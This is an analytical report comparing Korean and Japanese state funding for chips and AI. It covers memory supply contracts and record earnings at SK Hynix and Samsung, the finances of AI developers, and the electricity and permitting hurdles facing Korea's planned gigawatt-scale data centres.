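In November 2024 Japan's government promised more than 10 trillion yen of public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030, or about 1.4 trillion yen a year. Roughly 6 trillion of that is subsidies and research contracts, and the rest is investment and loan guarantees, which cost the state less if the projects succeed. For fiscal 2026, which began in April, the economy ministry budgeted about 1.23 trillion yen for chips and AI.

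| | Korea, 2027 | Japan, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for chips and AI | 21.3 trillion won | 1.23 trillion yen |
| In dollars | About $16 billion | About $8 billion |
| Share of 2025 GDP | About 0.8% | About 0.2% |

Korea therefore plans to spend about twice as much as Japan in dollars and four times as much as a share of GDP. This somewhat overstates the gap, because Korea's figure includes power lines, water and several ministries' programmes, while Japan's covers one ministry. The Korean science ministry's 9.4 trillion won alone is about 0.35% of Korea's GDP, still well above Japan's share. The two figures also cover different years, and Japan normally settles its next budget in late December.

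The two governments are paying for different things. Korea can leave the fabs to Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the world's three large memory makers, while Japan is trying to create an advanced chipmaker almost from nothing. Rapidus, founded in 2022, is building a foundry in Hokkaido to make 2-nanometre chips from 2027 with technology from IBM. By 2025 the Japanese government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen to Rapidus and planned to raise the total to about 2.9 trillion by fiscal 2027. Its first private shareholders, including Toyota and Sony, had put in only 7.3 billion yen. If Rapidus fails, Japanese taxpayers will bear most of the loss, whereas Samsung's and SK Hynix's shareholders would pay for an unwanted fab in Korea.

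Japan relies heavily on SoftBank, the telecoms and investment group, for AI models. A SoftBank subsidiary develops Japanese language models. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government would provide about 1 trillion yen over five years for a national model, to be built by a new company involving SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks. That is about $1.3 billion a year, compared with the $3.5 billion Korea has set aside for its frontier project in 2027.

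SoftBank is also converting a former Sharp factory in Sakai into a data centre of about 150 MW and building another in Tomakomai, Hokkaido, that it wants to expand beyond 300 MW. Both are small beside the 8.4 GW planned in Korea, but most of that capacity has not been built. SoftBank runs its models on Nvidia GPUs. It is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so Japan's main private champion in AI has a strong financial interest in an American competitor's success. LG and Upstage have less of a conflict of interest.

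### Whether Nvidia's machines give a country control

Both governments justify this spending by saying that a country needs AI it controls. In support of this view, Kan and colleagues write that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and delayed some OpenAI models, and they expect access to the strongest American models to become more restricted. Free Chinese models only partly solve this problem. A company that sells access to AI models and makes more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with the Chinese developer Moonshot to offer its Kimi K3 model, and a developer that publishes its models today may stop doing so. Kan and colleagues argue that a country can avoid these risks only by training its own model and running it on its own GPUs.

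Those GPUs come from Nvidia, an American company, and Washington can restrict their export. Korea has no replacement. Kan and colleagues judge that FuriosaAI and Rebellions are making progress but remain well behind Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer. The budget does little to change this. FNNews lists only one item for making Korean AI processors work better with models and services, at 20 billion won, or about half a percent of the money for Nvidia's GPUs.

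Depending on American AI models is riskier than depending on American chips, because an American company can cut off a foreign customer's access to its model in a day. GPUs already in Korea would keep running, and so would models whose weights are stored there. An export ban would stop Korea from buying the next generation of GPUs and might end software support, so its systems would fall behind over several years. Korea would have time to find another supplier or negotiate, and its bargaining position would be strong because Nvidia needs Korean memory. Japan has less to bargain with until Rapidus has customers.

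Hosting American companies gives a country much less control than owning a model. Kan and colleagues expect Korea to sell much of its new data centre capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI, but argue that the country could use more of it for its own AI if it had to. If Anthropic signs a ten-year lease for a gigawatt, though, the Korean government cannot take the machines back without paying compensation and frightening away other tenants. A few thousand GPUs owned by the state would be more useful in a crisis than a much larger number rented to someone else.

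A national model also needs users. Korean companies and academics told 김 that the state should be an early customer for the models it funds. They are right that a model nobody uses will soon be out of date, because its developer will lack the income and feedback to improve it. Buying Korean AI for public offices would help, as long as officials could still choose a foreign model when the Korean one was clearly worse.

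### Whether Nvidia wins and SK Hynix loses

In their September analysis, "Nvidia Wins, Hynix Loses", Kan and colleagues expect Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of new computing capacity. That could leave Nvidia with two major customers, or seven counting the big cloud companies, and nearly all of them are trying to design their own chips. Governments and national champions are new customers that cannot easily do the same. Nvidia promotes open models and national AI because both create GPU buyers among those who would otherwise rent a model from an American laboratory.

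Kan and colleagues warn that Korea's ambitions may not suit the shareholders of Samsung and SK Hynix, and they expect Nvidia to have secured good HBM prices for 2027. SK Hynix sells memory to Nvidia, while SK Telecom, which also belongs to SK Group, gets priority for Nvidia's scarce Vera Rubin systems. If SK Hynix accepted a lower price to help its sister company, its shareholders would pay for a benefit to SK Telecom's shareholders. A 10% discount on the estimated $400 billion of memory for Nvidia would cost SK Hynix's shareholders $40 billion, nearly half the price of SK Telecom's 2 GW data centre.

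The best reply is that SK Hynix did not need to make large concessions. In July 2026 Nvidia could not get enough memory, while SK Hynix had other customers waiting and could earn more from ordinary server memory than from HBM. A moderate discount in return for guaranteed volumes would protect SK Hynix in the next downturn, when such guarantees are worth most. New Nvidia customers also add to demand for HBM, and SK Hynix would be in a weaker position if two AI developers bought most of the world's accelerators.

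On the evidence so far, Nvidia's gain is much clearer than SK Hynix's loss. Nvidia sells more GPUs whether or not Korea's models succeed. Whether SK Hynix has lost money as a result depends on prices that neither company has published. Its HBM margins in 2027 should be the first clear indication.

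## Chip orders and sales since the summit

By the end of October 2026, SK Hynix had signed long-term supply agreements with 14 large customers and Samsung with 10. Both had also settled HBM volumes and prices for 2027 with their main customers. These agreements are much firmer than the letters of intent and MOU from July, but neither company has published a contract that accounts for the $750 billion or the $200 billion.

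### What the chipmakers have signed

Samsung explained the terms of its agreements on 30 July, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자 "글로벌 5대 고객과 LTA…메모리 60~70% 장기계약*. SK Hynix described its agreements to investors on 28 October, as 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, and Samsung gave an update on 29 October.

| | SK Hynix | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Customers at the end of July | Talks concluded with more than 10 | 5 signed, 5 close to signing |
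| Customers at the end of October | 14 signed | 10 signed, 10 more in talks |
| Share of capacity | More than 50% for 2027 and 2028 | Target of 60% to 70% |
| Usual length | Five years | Five years, then extended on a rolling basis |
| Price | Moves within an agreed range | Minimum price for standard products |
| Money in advance | Deposits, amount not published | Prepayments, about a quarter received by July |

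Such talks take months, so most of the agreements reached by the end of July were probably well advanced before Lee flew to San Francisco. On 29 July, SK Hynix was still negotiating how prices would change with the market, Money Today reported.

The agreements are large enough to make SK's July figure plausible for the first two years. SK Hynix's third-quarter sales were about $315 billion at an annual rate. Half of that is $158 billion, slightly more than the $150 billion a year implied by the $750 billion total. But the 14 customers may include companies that had no part in the summit, and the calculation depends on prices staying at their 2026 level.

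SK Hynix also told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. That includes volumes still under negotiation, which the company considers very likely to become orders. It said customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. Some of that demand may not be real, because buyers in a shortage often ask several suppliers for the same chips, or ask for more than they need in the hope of getting enough.

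It is not clear which agreements followed from the July documents. Samsung keeps the amounts confidential under non-disclosure agreements. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]* gives a detailed account of its October call but does not mention Broadcom, so Broadcom could be one of Samsung's ten signed customers, one of the ten still negotiating, or neither. Microsoft is probably among SK Hynix's 14, which include the largest cloud companies, but there is no public figure for its minimum purchases.

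### What Nvidia has committed to buy

Nvidia has disclosed more than the other buyers. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July, two days after the summit. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said they were "primarily for memory procurement" (Jon Peddie Research, 2026). They had reached $390 billion by the next quarterly report, on 17 November (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

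Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* attributes the whole $160 billion increase in commitments in the July quarter to memory, including the SK Hynix agreement. That figure is probably a little too high for memory, since Kress said only that most of the commitments were for memory. Even if SK Hynix had received all $160 billion, it would be less than a third of the $500 billion that SK and Nvidia announced.

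The two quarterly increases add up to $271 billion. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) reports that Samsung and Micron share these orders with SK Hynix. If SK Hynix had half, its share would be about $135 billion, or a third of the $400 billion of memory estimated earlier for the Nvidia partnership. Because the total of outstanding orders falls whenever a supplier delivers, Nvidia must have placed more than $271 billion in new orders, and SK Hynix's share could be higher.

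Financial News (2026) reported that the July commitments are also concentrated in Nvidia's financial years 2027 to 2029. The last of those years ends in January 2029, about halfway through the five years that Korean officials described. Nvidia has therefore made substantial purchase commitments for the first half of the period, but most of the second half still appears to depend on the letter of intent. In its August results, Nvidia called the SK Hynix deal a "multiyear technology partnership".

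In November, Nvidia (2026) announced an agreement to buy more substrates, the small circuit boards on which chips are mounted, from another Samsung company, Samsung Electro-Mechanics. The agreement is not part of the $950 billion.

### Record sales, mostly from higher prices

SK hynix (2026) reported third-quarter sales of 104.6 trillion won, its first quarter above 100 trillion. Samsung's chip division had sales of 147.1 trillion won, according to *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026). The dollar figures below use the late-October rate of 1,327 won to the dollar.

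| | SK Hynix | Samsung chip division |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Q3 2026 | 104.6 trillion won | 147.1 trillion won |
| Operating profit, Q3 2026 | 83.3 trillion won | 106.5 trillion won |
| Operating profit, Q2 2026 | About 60 trillion won | About 89 trillion won |
| Operating margin, Q3 2026 | 80% | 72% |
| Q3 sales at an annual rate | $315 billion | $443 billion |
| July deals, average per year | $150 billion | $40 billion to $44 billion |

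SK Hynix's second-quarter sales were about 79 trillion won, judging by the growth rates in 杨 (2026), *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. Ansari and Kyal (2026) of S&P Global write that sales were slightly below analysts' forecasts because DRAM sales were weaker than expected, although profit was higher. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that both sales and operating profit beat forecasts in the third quarter.

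Higher prices accounted for most of the growth. SK Hynix shipped about 10% more DRAM than in the second quarter, while its average DRAM price rose by nearly 30%. TrendForce had forecast that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise 13% to 18% in the quarter. SK Hynix's average also rose because it sold more HBM4, which costs more than the previous generation, so the two price figures are not exactly comparable.

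SK Hynix's sales include flash memory. Its DRAM sales alone, estimated from its market share, were running at about $220 billion a year in the third quarter. The SK agreements, estimated to include $600 billion to $650 billion of memory, would take a little over half of those DRAM sales each year. The July total is therefore easier to reach than it looked at the summit, though mainly because memory has become more expensive.

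Because the won had strengthened, the $950 billion was worth 1,261 trillion won at the late-October exchange rate, 114 trillion less than at the summit, although the agreements had not changed. Currency movements also cost SK Hynix 11.6 trillion won in the third quarter, and the company wrote down its investments by 22.9 trillion. Its net profit was 39.8 trillion won, less than half its operating profit.

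Nvidia's shares fell 5% on the first trading day after the summit. On 30 July, the fourth trading day, Samsung's shares rose more than 8% after its results came out, but lost nearly all of the gain during its call with investors, according to *三星电话会* (董, 2026). SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9% on 28 October after its third-quarter results. The Samsung and SK Hynix moves are poor evidence of how Korean investors valued the San Francisco deals, because they followed earnings reports.

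On the same October call, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said that the company's American flash memory subsidiary, Solidigm, had dropped plans to list its shares because markets were volatile and chip stocks were falling.

### Samsung's gains in HBM4

Samsung's HBM4 sales more than tripled in the third quarter and made up 60% of its HBM revenue, as it had predicted in July, according to S&P Global (2026). Samsung believes it has already met its second-half goal of matching its DRAM market share in HBM. That would put its HBM share at about 38%, up from 33% in the second quarter. SK Hynix was slower to switch to HBM4, which it expected to overtake the previous generation only in the fourth quarter.

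Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 at what it calls target prices, and customers are asking for more. SK Hynix said that its 2027 prices reflected HBM4's higher value and that it expected the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow significantly. This somewhat weakens Kan and colleagues' argument that Nvidia got favourable HBM prices at SK Hynix's expense. However, SK Hynix did not say how large the remaining gap would be, and it may still have given Nvidia a discount.

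Nvidia's forecasts support this reading. It expects its gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January. On forecast sales of $130 billion, that would reduce gross profit by more than $4 billion. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge* (2026) had already identified scarce memory as a pressure on Nvidia's margins. Nvidia has responded by revising its pricing for the next financial year, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

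Buyers are also trying to use less memory per accelerator. SK Hynix confirmed that some customers were moving from stacks of 12 DRAM layers to stacks of eight, and Chinese media reports named Nvidia as one of them. A 36-gigabyte stack of 12 layers has 3 gigabytes per layer, so eight layers of the same chips would hold 24 gigabytes. If the next generation fits 4 gigabytes in each layer, eight layers would hold 32 gigabytes, 4 less than the 12-layer stack.

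SK Hynix argues that customers simply want to build more accelerators from a limited supply, and that more stacks mean more base chips and packaging work. That argument is convincing as long as every stack sells. But it also means that accelerator designers can manage with less memory than they had planned, and they may keep doing so if prices stay high.

### How much of the Broadcom deal could be foundry work

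Samsung's foundry business is growing but small. The chip division's sales outside memory, including chips Samsung designs itself, were 6.4 trillion won in the third quarter, or about $19 billion at an annual rate. If half of Broadcom's $200 billion were for foundry work, that work would bring in at least $20 billion a year and more than double the division's non-memory sales. Memory therefore probably makes up most of the Broadcom figure, at least in the early years.

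Samsung's foundry has more customers than before, and the company expects it to win more than twice as many 2-nanometre projects in 2026 as in 2025, including orders from large cloud companies. Samsung forecasts that chips for AI and other high-performance computing will provide over half of foundry revenue in 2027. It has started running the cleanroom and moving in equipment at its first plant in Taylor, Texas.

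None of this shows that Samsung has begun making Broadcom's AI accelerators. A chip usually takes years to go from design to volume production. Samsung also counts projects, which can differ enormously in value. Analysts believe the foundry and chip design businesses were still losing money in the third quarter, according to 권. A large Broadcom order would help fill the expensive Texas plant, so Samsung has reason to offer attractive prices.

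### Prices, supply and competitors in 2027

Samsung and SK Hynix both expect the shortage to outlast 2027. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reported that Samsung told investors demand would exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026. Samsung expects supply to remain tight in 2028. SK Hynix now expects the shortage to last until 2030. In June it had forecast at least three years, so its outlook has become more optimistic for chipmakers as prices have risen. Both companies benefit when customers believe that chips will stay scarce.

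New plants support the forecast for 2027. Samsung says it takes more than three years to build a fab and begin production, so little additional capacity can come online before 2028. SK Hynix expects the amount of DRAM demand the industry can meet to grow by about 25% in 2027, about the same rate as in 2026. It will start production at its first Yongin fab in 2027 and raise its capital spending significantly.

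Supply can still grow faster than these forecasts imply. SK Hynix expected to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, as it moved to a finer manufacturing process and filled its new M15X plant. That increase would match the growth it expects from the market in a year, although it cannot repeat it without more cleanrooms.

Micron is competing for the same orders and already supplies part of Nvidia's memory. Chinese makers are more likely to threaten the Korean companies' sales of ordinary DRAM. The three largest manufacturers had 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, leaving 13% for China's CXMT and all other makers. If CXMT takes more of the market for phone and PC memory, Samsung and SK Hynix will find it harder to return to those customers after a fall in AI demand.

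US trade policy adds a smaller uncertainty. Under the November 2025 agreement, Washington can put a high tariff on Korean memory as long as comparable competitors pay it too. Much of the HBM goes to Taiwan for packaging first, so American buyers would pay for a tariff mainly through higher prices for finished servers. Micron would gain if its American plants were exempt. Nvidia's $130 billion forecast includes no sales of data centre processors to China, so the current orders do not depend on Washington or Beijing allowing that trade. Any relaxation of the restrictions would increase demand for HBM.

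### Whether the buyers can pay

Nvidia can easily pay for its memory as long as its sales keep growing. It had revenue of $115.8 billion in the third quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, and returned $28 billion to shareholders. At the sales and margin it forecasts for the next quarter, its production costs would be about $37 billion. Its $390 billion of supply commitments equals more than two and a half years of costs at that rate.

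In August Nvidia forecast that sales would grow about 70% in its 2028 financial year, and it raised the forecast in November. With 70% growth, it would use up the $390 billion of chips in less than two years. If sales stopped growing, it would have to keep accepting the chips for much longer, and newer memory might have replaced them by then.

Its customers' finances therefore matter more than its own. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that the five largest cloud companies would spend nearly $800 billion on capital investment in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. It also put the cloud industry's backlog of services ordered but not yet delivered at more than $2 trillion. TrendForce expected memory to take 68% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2027. That share of $1.3 trillion would be about $880 billion, more than the whole DRAM industry's annualized third-quarter sales. Even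 if the total includes flash memory, spending that much would require much higher prices or far more chips than the industry is likely to produce.

About half of Nvidia's data centre business comes from customers other than the largest cloud companies, according to Estrada's (2026) *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*. This makes Nvidia less dependent on five buyers. But these other customers include young companies that borrow heavily to buy GPUs and rent them out, and Nvidia is supporting some of the projects. It has promised up to $105 billion of credit support for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia might lose a customer and have to cover OpenAI's debts at the same time.

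Anthropic is the clearest example of a company whose spending commitments exceed its income. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. It also had an operating loss of $567 million.

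That comparison overstates the burden of the commitments if Anthropic keeps growing. Its revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier and up about 47% from the previous quarter. Two more quarters at that pace would bring it to about $37 billion a quarter, or $147 billion a year. The commitments, spread over ten years, would then take about 60% of revenue. But quarterly growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before, and another slowdown of that size would leave Anthropic dependent on new investors or lenders.

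Anthropic's commitments probably also make up part of the cloud companies' $2 trillion backlog. The backlog is evidence of demand, but it depends on customers keeping their commitments, and a few AI developers account for a lot of it. If Anthropic cut its plans, cloud companies would need fewer accelerators, Nvidia would need less HBM, and Anthropic might also buy less directly from Samsung and SK Hynix.

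The Bank of England gave a similar warning in late November, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area could spread. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during 2026. That is well under half of the capital spending Nvidia expects from the top five, so they can still pay for most of their investment without bonds. The large cloud companies look able to pay in 2027 and 2028, the years the signed supply agreements cover best. AI developers and smaller cloud companies are more likely to cancel orders.

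### What a fall in demand would cost

Hsiao (2026) argues in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* that memory is moving away from its usual cycle of boom and bust, at least for now. The new agreements give Samsung and SK Hynix more protection than they had in earlier downturns, but how much more depends mainly on the minimum prices, which neither company has published.

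At the third-quarter rate, SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division would together have annual sales of 1,007 trillion won, costs of 247 trillion and an operating profit of 759 trillion. In one scenario, AI companies cut their spending and market prices fall by half. Customers with long-term agreements, assumed to take 60% of output, still buy everything they promised. The other customers buy a quarter less, so total volume falls by 10%. Costs stay the same, because a fab is expensive to run even when not full.

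The table compares agreements that set a minimum price at 70% of the third-quarter level with agreements whose minimum is too low to matter. It applies the same price change to all the companies' chip sales, including Samsung's small foundry business.

| Market price and contract terms | Sales, trillion won | Operating profit, trillion won |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2026 price | 1,007 | 759 |
| Half, with a 70% minimum | 574 | 326 |
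| Half, with no effective minimum | 453 | 206 |
| One-third, with a 70% minimum | 523 | 276 |
| One-third, with no effective minimum | 302 | 55 |

If prices fell by half, a 70% minimum would be worth 120 trillion won a year to the two companies. But the real minimum may be much lower. Samsung said it set the minimum for standard products high enough to cover the risk of its future investments. In the third quarter, the two companies' costs were only about a quarter of their sales, so a minimum far below 70% could still cover that risk. The two rows without an effective minimum may therefore be closer to what would happen.

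Customers might also refuse to pay the minimum. A cloud company that could buy DRAM on the open market for half the 2026 price would have good reason to demand new terms from its supplier, even at the risk of losing its deposit. Samsung had received only about a quarter of its agreed prepayments by July. Samsung and SK Hynix will be better able to refuse such demands once they hold more of their customers' prepayments.

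If three-quarters of the two companies' chip sales are exports from Korea, a halving of prices with a 70% minimum would reduce Korean exports by about $245 billion a year. With no effective minimum, the loss would be about $313 billion. These losses equal about a third and over two-fifths of Korea's 2025 goods exports, which were roughly $710 billion. They would be a smaller share of current exports, because the chip boom has raised exports a great deal since 2025.

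The government would also lose tax revenue. In the milder case, operating profit would be 433 trillion won lower. At a tax rate of about 25%, before any deductions for investment, the lost revenue would be 108 trillion won a year, more than half of the Future Response Fund's expected opening balance.

Both companies could survive such a year. Samsung had net cash of 167.6 trillion won at the end of June, and SK Hynix had 98.7 trillion at the end of September. But SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, so its reserves for a downturn depend on how long the high profits last.

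## Power, permits and construction for the data centres

The June plan would give South Korea 8.4 GW of new AI data centres in about three years. All its existing data centres have a combined capacity of 2.57 GW. National electricity demand peaks at about 106 GW (Kim, 2025, *Innovating for Tomorrow's Energy Landscape*), so the new sites would add about 8% to that peak if they all ran at full power.

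The data centres would compete with the new chip plants for electricity. The four southwestern fabs need 6.3 GW, and KEPCO, the state power company, has agreed to supply the first 3 GW from 2029, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KEPCO to Supply 3GW to 'Honam Semiconductor' from 2029*. Together, the fabs and data centres would add 11.4 GW of demand by about the end of the decade. In Kim's figures, the national peak grows by only 12.1 GW between 2025 and 2030. That growth may already include some of the data centres, but it leaves little room for other new demand. A later government assessment that includes the megaprojects puts the peak at 158.4 to 165 GW by 2040, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ambition faces power crunch* (2026).

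Data centres also run day and night. At full power, 8.4 GW of data centres would use about 74 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice the 30 terawatt-hours projected for all Korean data centres in 2038 (The Asia Business Daily, *2038 Data Center Power Consumption Projected at 30 TWh*).

### Why power from the south and east cannot easily reach Seoul

Many of Korea's nuclear and coal plants are on the east coast, and the southwest often has spare electricity. Most data centres are around Seoul, and too few transmission lines connect them to these regions. Builders started one 345-kilovolt line, from North Dangjin to Shin Tangjeong, in 2003 and finished it in December 2024, 12 years late, according to S&P Global. A direct-current line from the east coast towards Seoul was due in December 2019, and in 2025 Kim expected it to open six and a half years late.

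Local opposition is one reason for the delays. In Hanam, on the edge of Seoul, residents fought the expansion of the substation where the east coast power would arrive. The Asia Business Daily's *Donghaean-Metropolitan Transmission Line "Terminus"* reports that coal plants in Donghae and Samcheok had to stop generating because they could not send their electricity out. KEPCO also plans 1,153 km of lines to bring power from the east coast and the southwest to the Yongin chip plants. The lines are due in 2036, and Digital Today considers even that date uncertain.

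The government therefore wants new data centres built where power is available. A fibre-optic cable is much easier to lay than a high-voltage line, and someone waiting several seconds for a model's answer will not notice the extra milliseconds of delay from Donghae. One expert told Digital Today that new permits in the Seoul area were almost impossible in the short term and that developers should build elsewhere until the lines improve after 2030. In November 2026 the government tightened its grid rules for data centres around Seoul and eased them in other regions, according to Telecompaper's *Korea tightens power grid rules for Seoul data centres, eases regional development*.

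### What the government promised in June

At the June briefing, the climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, promised to deliver more than 8 GW on time to data centres in four regions outside Seoul. The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects* reports that the government would support this by publishing the spare capacity at 345-kilovolt substations, speeding up grid assessments outside the Seoul area and introducing a special electricity rate for AI data centres. Publishing spare capacity would let developers rule out a site with no power before buying the land.

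Each site would get its own mix of renewable, nuclear and fossil power. The government also wants to raise renewable capacity to 100 GW and add nuclear plants, small modular reactors and storage. A reactor ordered in 2026 would not be running by 2029, and solar panels produce nothing at night. The first data centres would therefore have to rely heavily on existing nuclear, coal and gas plants.

The minister also promised 650,000 tons of water, but that was for the southwestern chip plants. The amount of water the data centres need depends on how they are cooled. GS chose the east coast partly because it could use seawater for cooling later, but it has not announced a cooling design.

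### Which measures have become law

Parliament had already passed the AI Data Center Special Act, the main law on permits, on 7 May. It takes effect in March 2027, according to Digital Today's *AI strategy committee begins preparations to implement AIDC special act*. A developer will be able to apply for the main grid, traffic, building and fire safety permits in a single process. If an agency does not refuse within a set period, the law treats the permit as granted. Shin & Kim's *Special Act on the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Industry* (2026) puts the limit for a grid assessment at 150 days. Bizhankook reports that the government can also designate special zones outside the Seoul area, where companies are exempt from several charges.

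The grid assessment is the hardest of these permits to obtain. Anyone who wants to use 10 megawatts (MW) or more must score at least 70 out of 100 points, 60 of which are for technical criteria, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government*. Between August 2024 and June 2026, developers applied for 67.4 GW, 93% of it for data centres, but only 7 GW had completed the full review, according to 최 (2026) in *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터*. The applications total well over half of Korea's peak demand, so developers will probably never build most of those projects.

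On 20 November the science ministry announced a fast track for grid assessments, including for gigawatt-scale sites. Projects in the special zones would skip the non-technical part, according to Edaily's *AI데이터센터 전력평가 '급행열차' 탄다…GW급도 우선 처리* (2026). Draft rules would also exempt data centres of up to 50 MW outside the Seoul area. The megaproject sites are far above that limit. The drafters plan to count a site's total contracted power when it expands, which should stop developers from splitting a large project into small ones.

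The exemption could also make it easier to reserve power without using it. Existing rules require a developer to apply for a grid connection within a year of the assessment, but 최 found no such deadline in the draft rules for exempt data centres. A company could therefore hold scarce capacity for years while another that was ready to build went without.

Progress on other measures has been mixed:

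- **Transmission lines.** On 20 August parliament passed three laws that let private companies build lines, which only KEPCO could do before, Segye Ilbo reports. This should bring in money and builders, but private companies will face the same local opposition.
- **Technical standards.** An AI data centre's power use can change by megawatts within a thousandth of a second, which can disturb the grid. The government promised connection standards for such sites by the end of 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *AI 데이터센터 전력 0.001초마다 '출렁'…정부, 전용 그리드코드 만든다*. On 4 December ZDNet Korea was still reporting calls for them, along with demands for tax credits as generous as the chip industry's.
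- **Direct purchases.** Parliament dropped a clause that would have let data centres outside the Seoul area buy electricity directly from gas plants, according to Digital Today. The final act allows direct purchases only of renewable power.

The special electricity rate does not seem to have been settled by the end of October. Eo Gi-gu, a member of parliament from Lee's party, was then asking the government to change the basic charge for data centres that start up in stages, Electronic Times reported. Large customers pay this charge for access to capacity, on top of the electricity they use. A site that has reserved 1.2 GW but runs only 100 MW could therefore pay for capacity it does not need yet. Lowering the charge would help developers through their first years but would also make hoarding capacity cheaper.

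### Anthropic's condition

Anthropic's possible expansion from 1 GW to 2 or 3 GW also depends on approvals. Amodei told Lee in San Francisco, "Please help us secure them quickly," and Lee replied, "Speed is one thing I'm known for," according to The Korea Herald. Kim Yong-beom, who described the conversation to reporters, said Amodei had called Korea the best place to build a data centre quickly.

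The first permits at Donghae support Lee's answer. Before the new act took effect, GS signed an agreement with the province and the city in July, the grid assessment was finished within three months, and the city issued a building permit in October. But the permits were for only 100 MW, and the president's office had a strong interest in the project. A gigawatt for Anthropic would be ten times as much power, and a quick permit would not provide it if the necessary lines and substations had not been built.

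### How far each site has got

None of the new capacity was operating by early December 2026. The table gives the latest stage announced for each site or project. The SK Telecom projects with Nvidia and Anthropic probably overlap with SK's regional sites, so adding the sizes together could count some capacity twice.

| Site or project | Planned size | Latest stage | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS, Donghae | 2.4 GW | Construction of the first 100 MW | Second quarter of 2028 |
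| SK and AWS, Ulsan | About 100 MW, later up to 1 GW | First part under construction, expansion planned | Second half of 2027 |
| SK, southwest, central region and Daegu area | 4 GW | Plan | In stages from 2029 |
| SK Telecom and Nvidia | Up to 2 GW | Letter of intent | First site in 2027 |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic | About 1 GW | MOU | None |
| Naver, Sejong | 200 MW, later 1 GW | Financing agreed with conditions | First 55 MW in first half of 2027 |

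GS broke ground on the Donghae data centre on 28 November, with Lee at the ceremony. It was the first gigawatt-scale data centre in the megaprojects to start construction, according to 박's *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 시동… GS, 1.2GW 동해센터 첫삽* (2026). The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026) reports that Lee called the global AI race "a silent war at the national level" and said the site would help attract early investment from global companies.

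Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026) reports that construction has begun on a 100 MW section, about 4% of the planned 2.4 GW, which has its building and power permits. GS plans to complete the first 1.2 GW phase in 2029 and the second in 2030, both a year later than it planned in July, according to w.media's *Gangwon and GS sign agreement for 2.4 GW AI data center campus* (2026). The main industrial site has room for 700 MW of the first phase, and the other 500 MW will go on additional land.

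The first phase accounts for 15 trillion of GS's 30 trillion won. GPUs and memory could bring the total to 120 trillion won, or about $90 billion (장, 2026, *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점"*), which leaves 90 trillion won for computing equipment. At the 385 million won per GPU in the 2027 state budget, that would buy about 234,000 GPUs, which would use only 0.6 GW at 2,500 watts each. At the price the state paid for its first 13,000 GPUs, it would buy about 800,000, enough to use 2 GW. The 120 trillion won is therefore probably too low for a site full of the newest GPUs.

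Power is the biggest gap in the Donghae plan. The province has proposed supplying the site in stages from two nearby substations, according to *'송전제약 PPA' 동해 GS AI데이터센터 전력 해법 될까* (이, 2026). In September, the province signed an MOU with KEPCO, according to *Gangwon State, KEPCO to Expand Power Infrastructure for AI Data Center* (Kim, 2026). But Voltgrid News found no named power source or transmission upgrade for the 1.2 GW, and no confirmed tenant, GPU supplier or financing partner.

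A GS company owns the 1.19 GW Bukpyeong coal plant next to the site, one of the plants that had to stop for lack of transmission lines. *GS AI Infra*, from the data centre directory Baxtel, states that the campus will draw power directly from the plant. GS has not confirmed this, but it would make commercial sense because the plant could sell electricity that it cannot send to Seoul. Even at full output, the plant could supply only half of the planned 2.4 GW, and the site would need backup whenever one of its two units stopped. GS would also need another legal basis for the deal, because the new act allows direct purchases only of renewable power.

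SK's position is harder to judge. Its chairman, Chey Tae-won, said in June that SK would start with 5 GW in places where it had already secured land and power, Han reports. If that means SK has signed supply contracts, it is well ahead of GS. It could also mean only that the sites had passed a first review. By June, 33 GW of applications had passed that review but had not completed the full one. Of SK's 5 GW, only the project of about 100 MW at Ulsan is known to be under construction.

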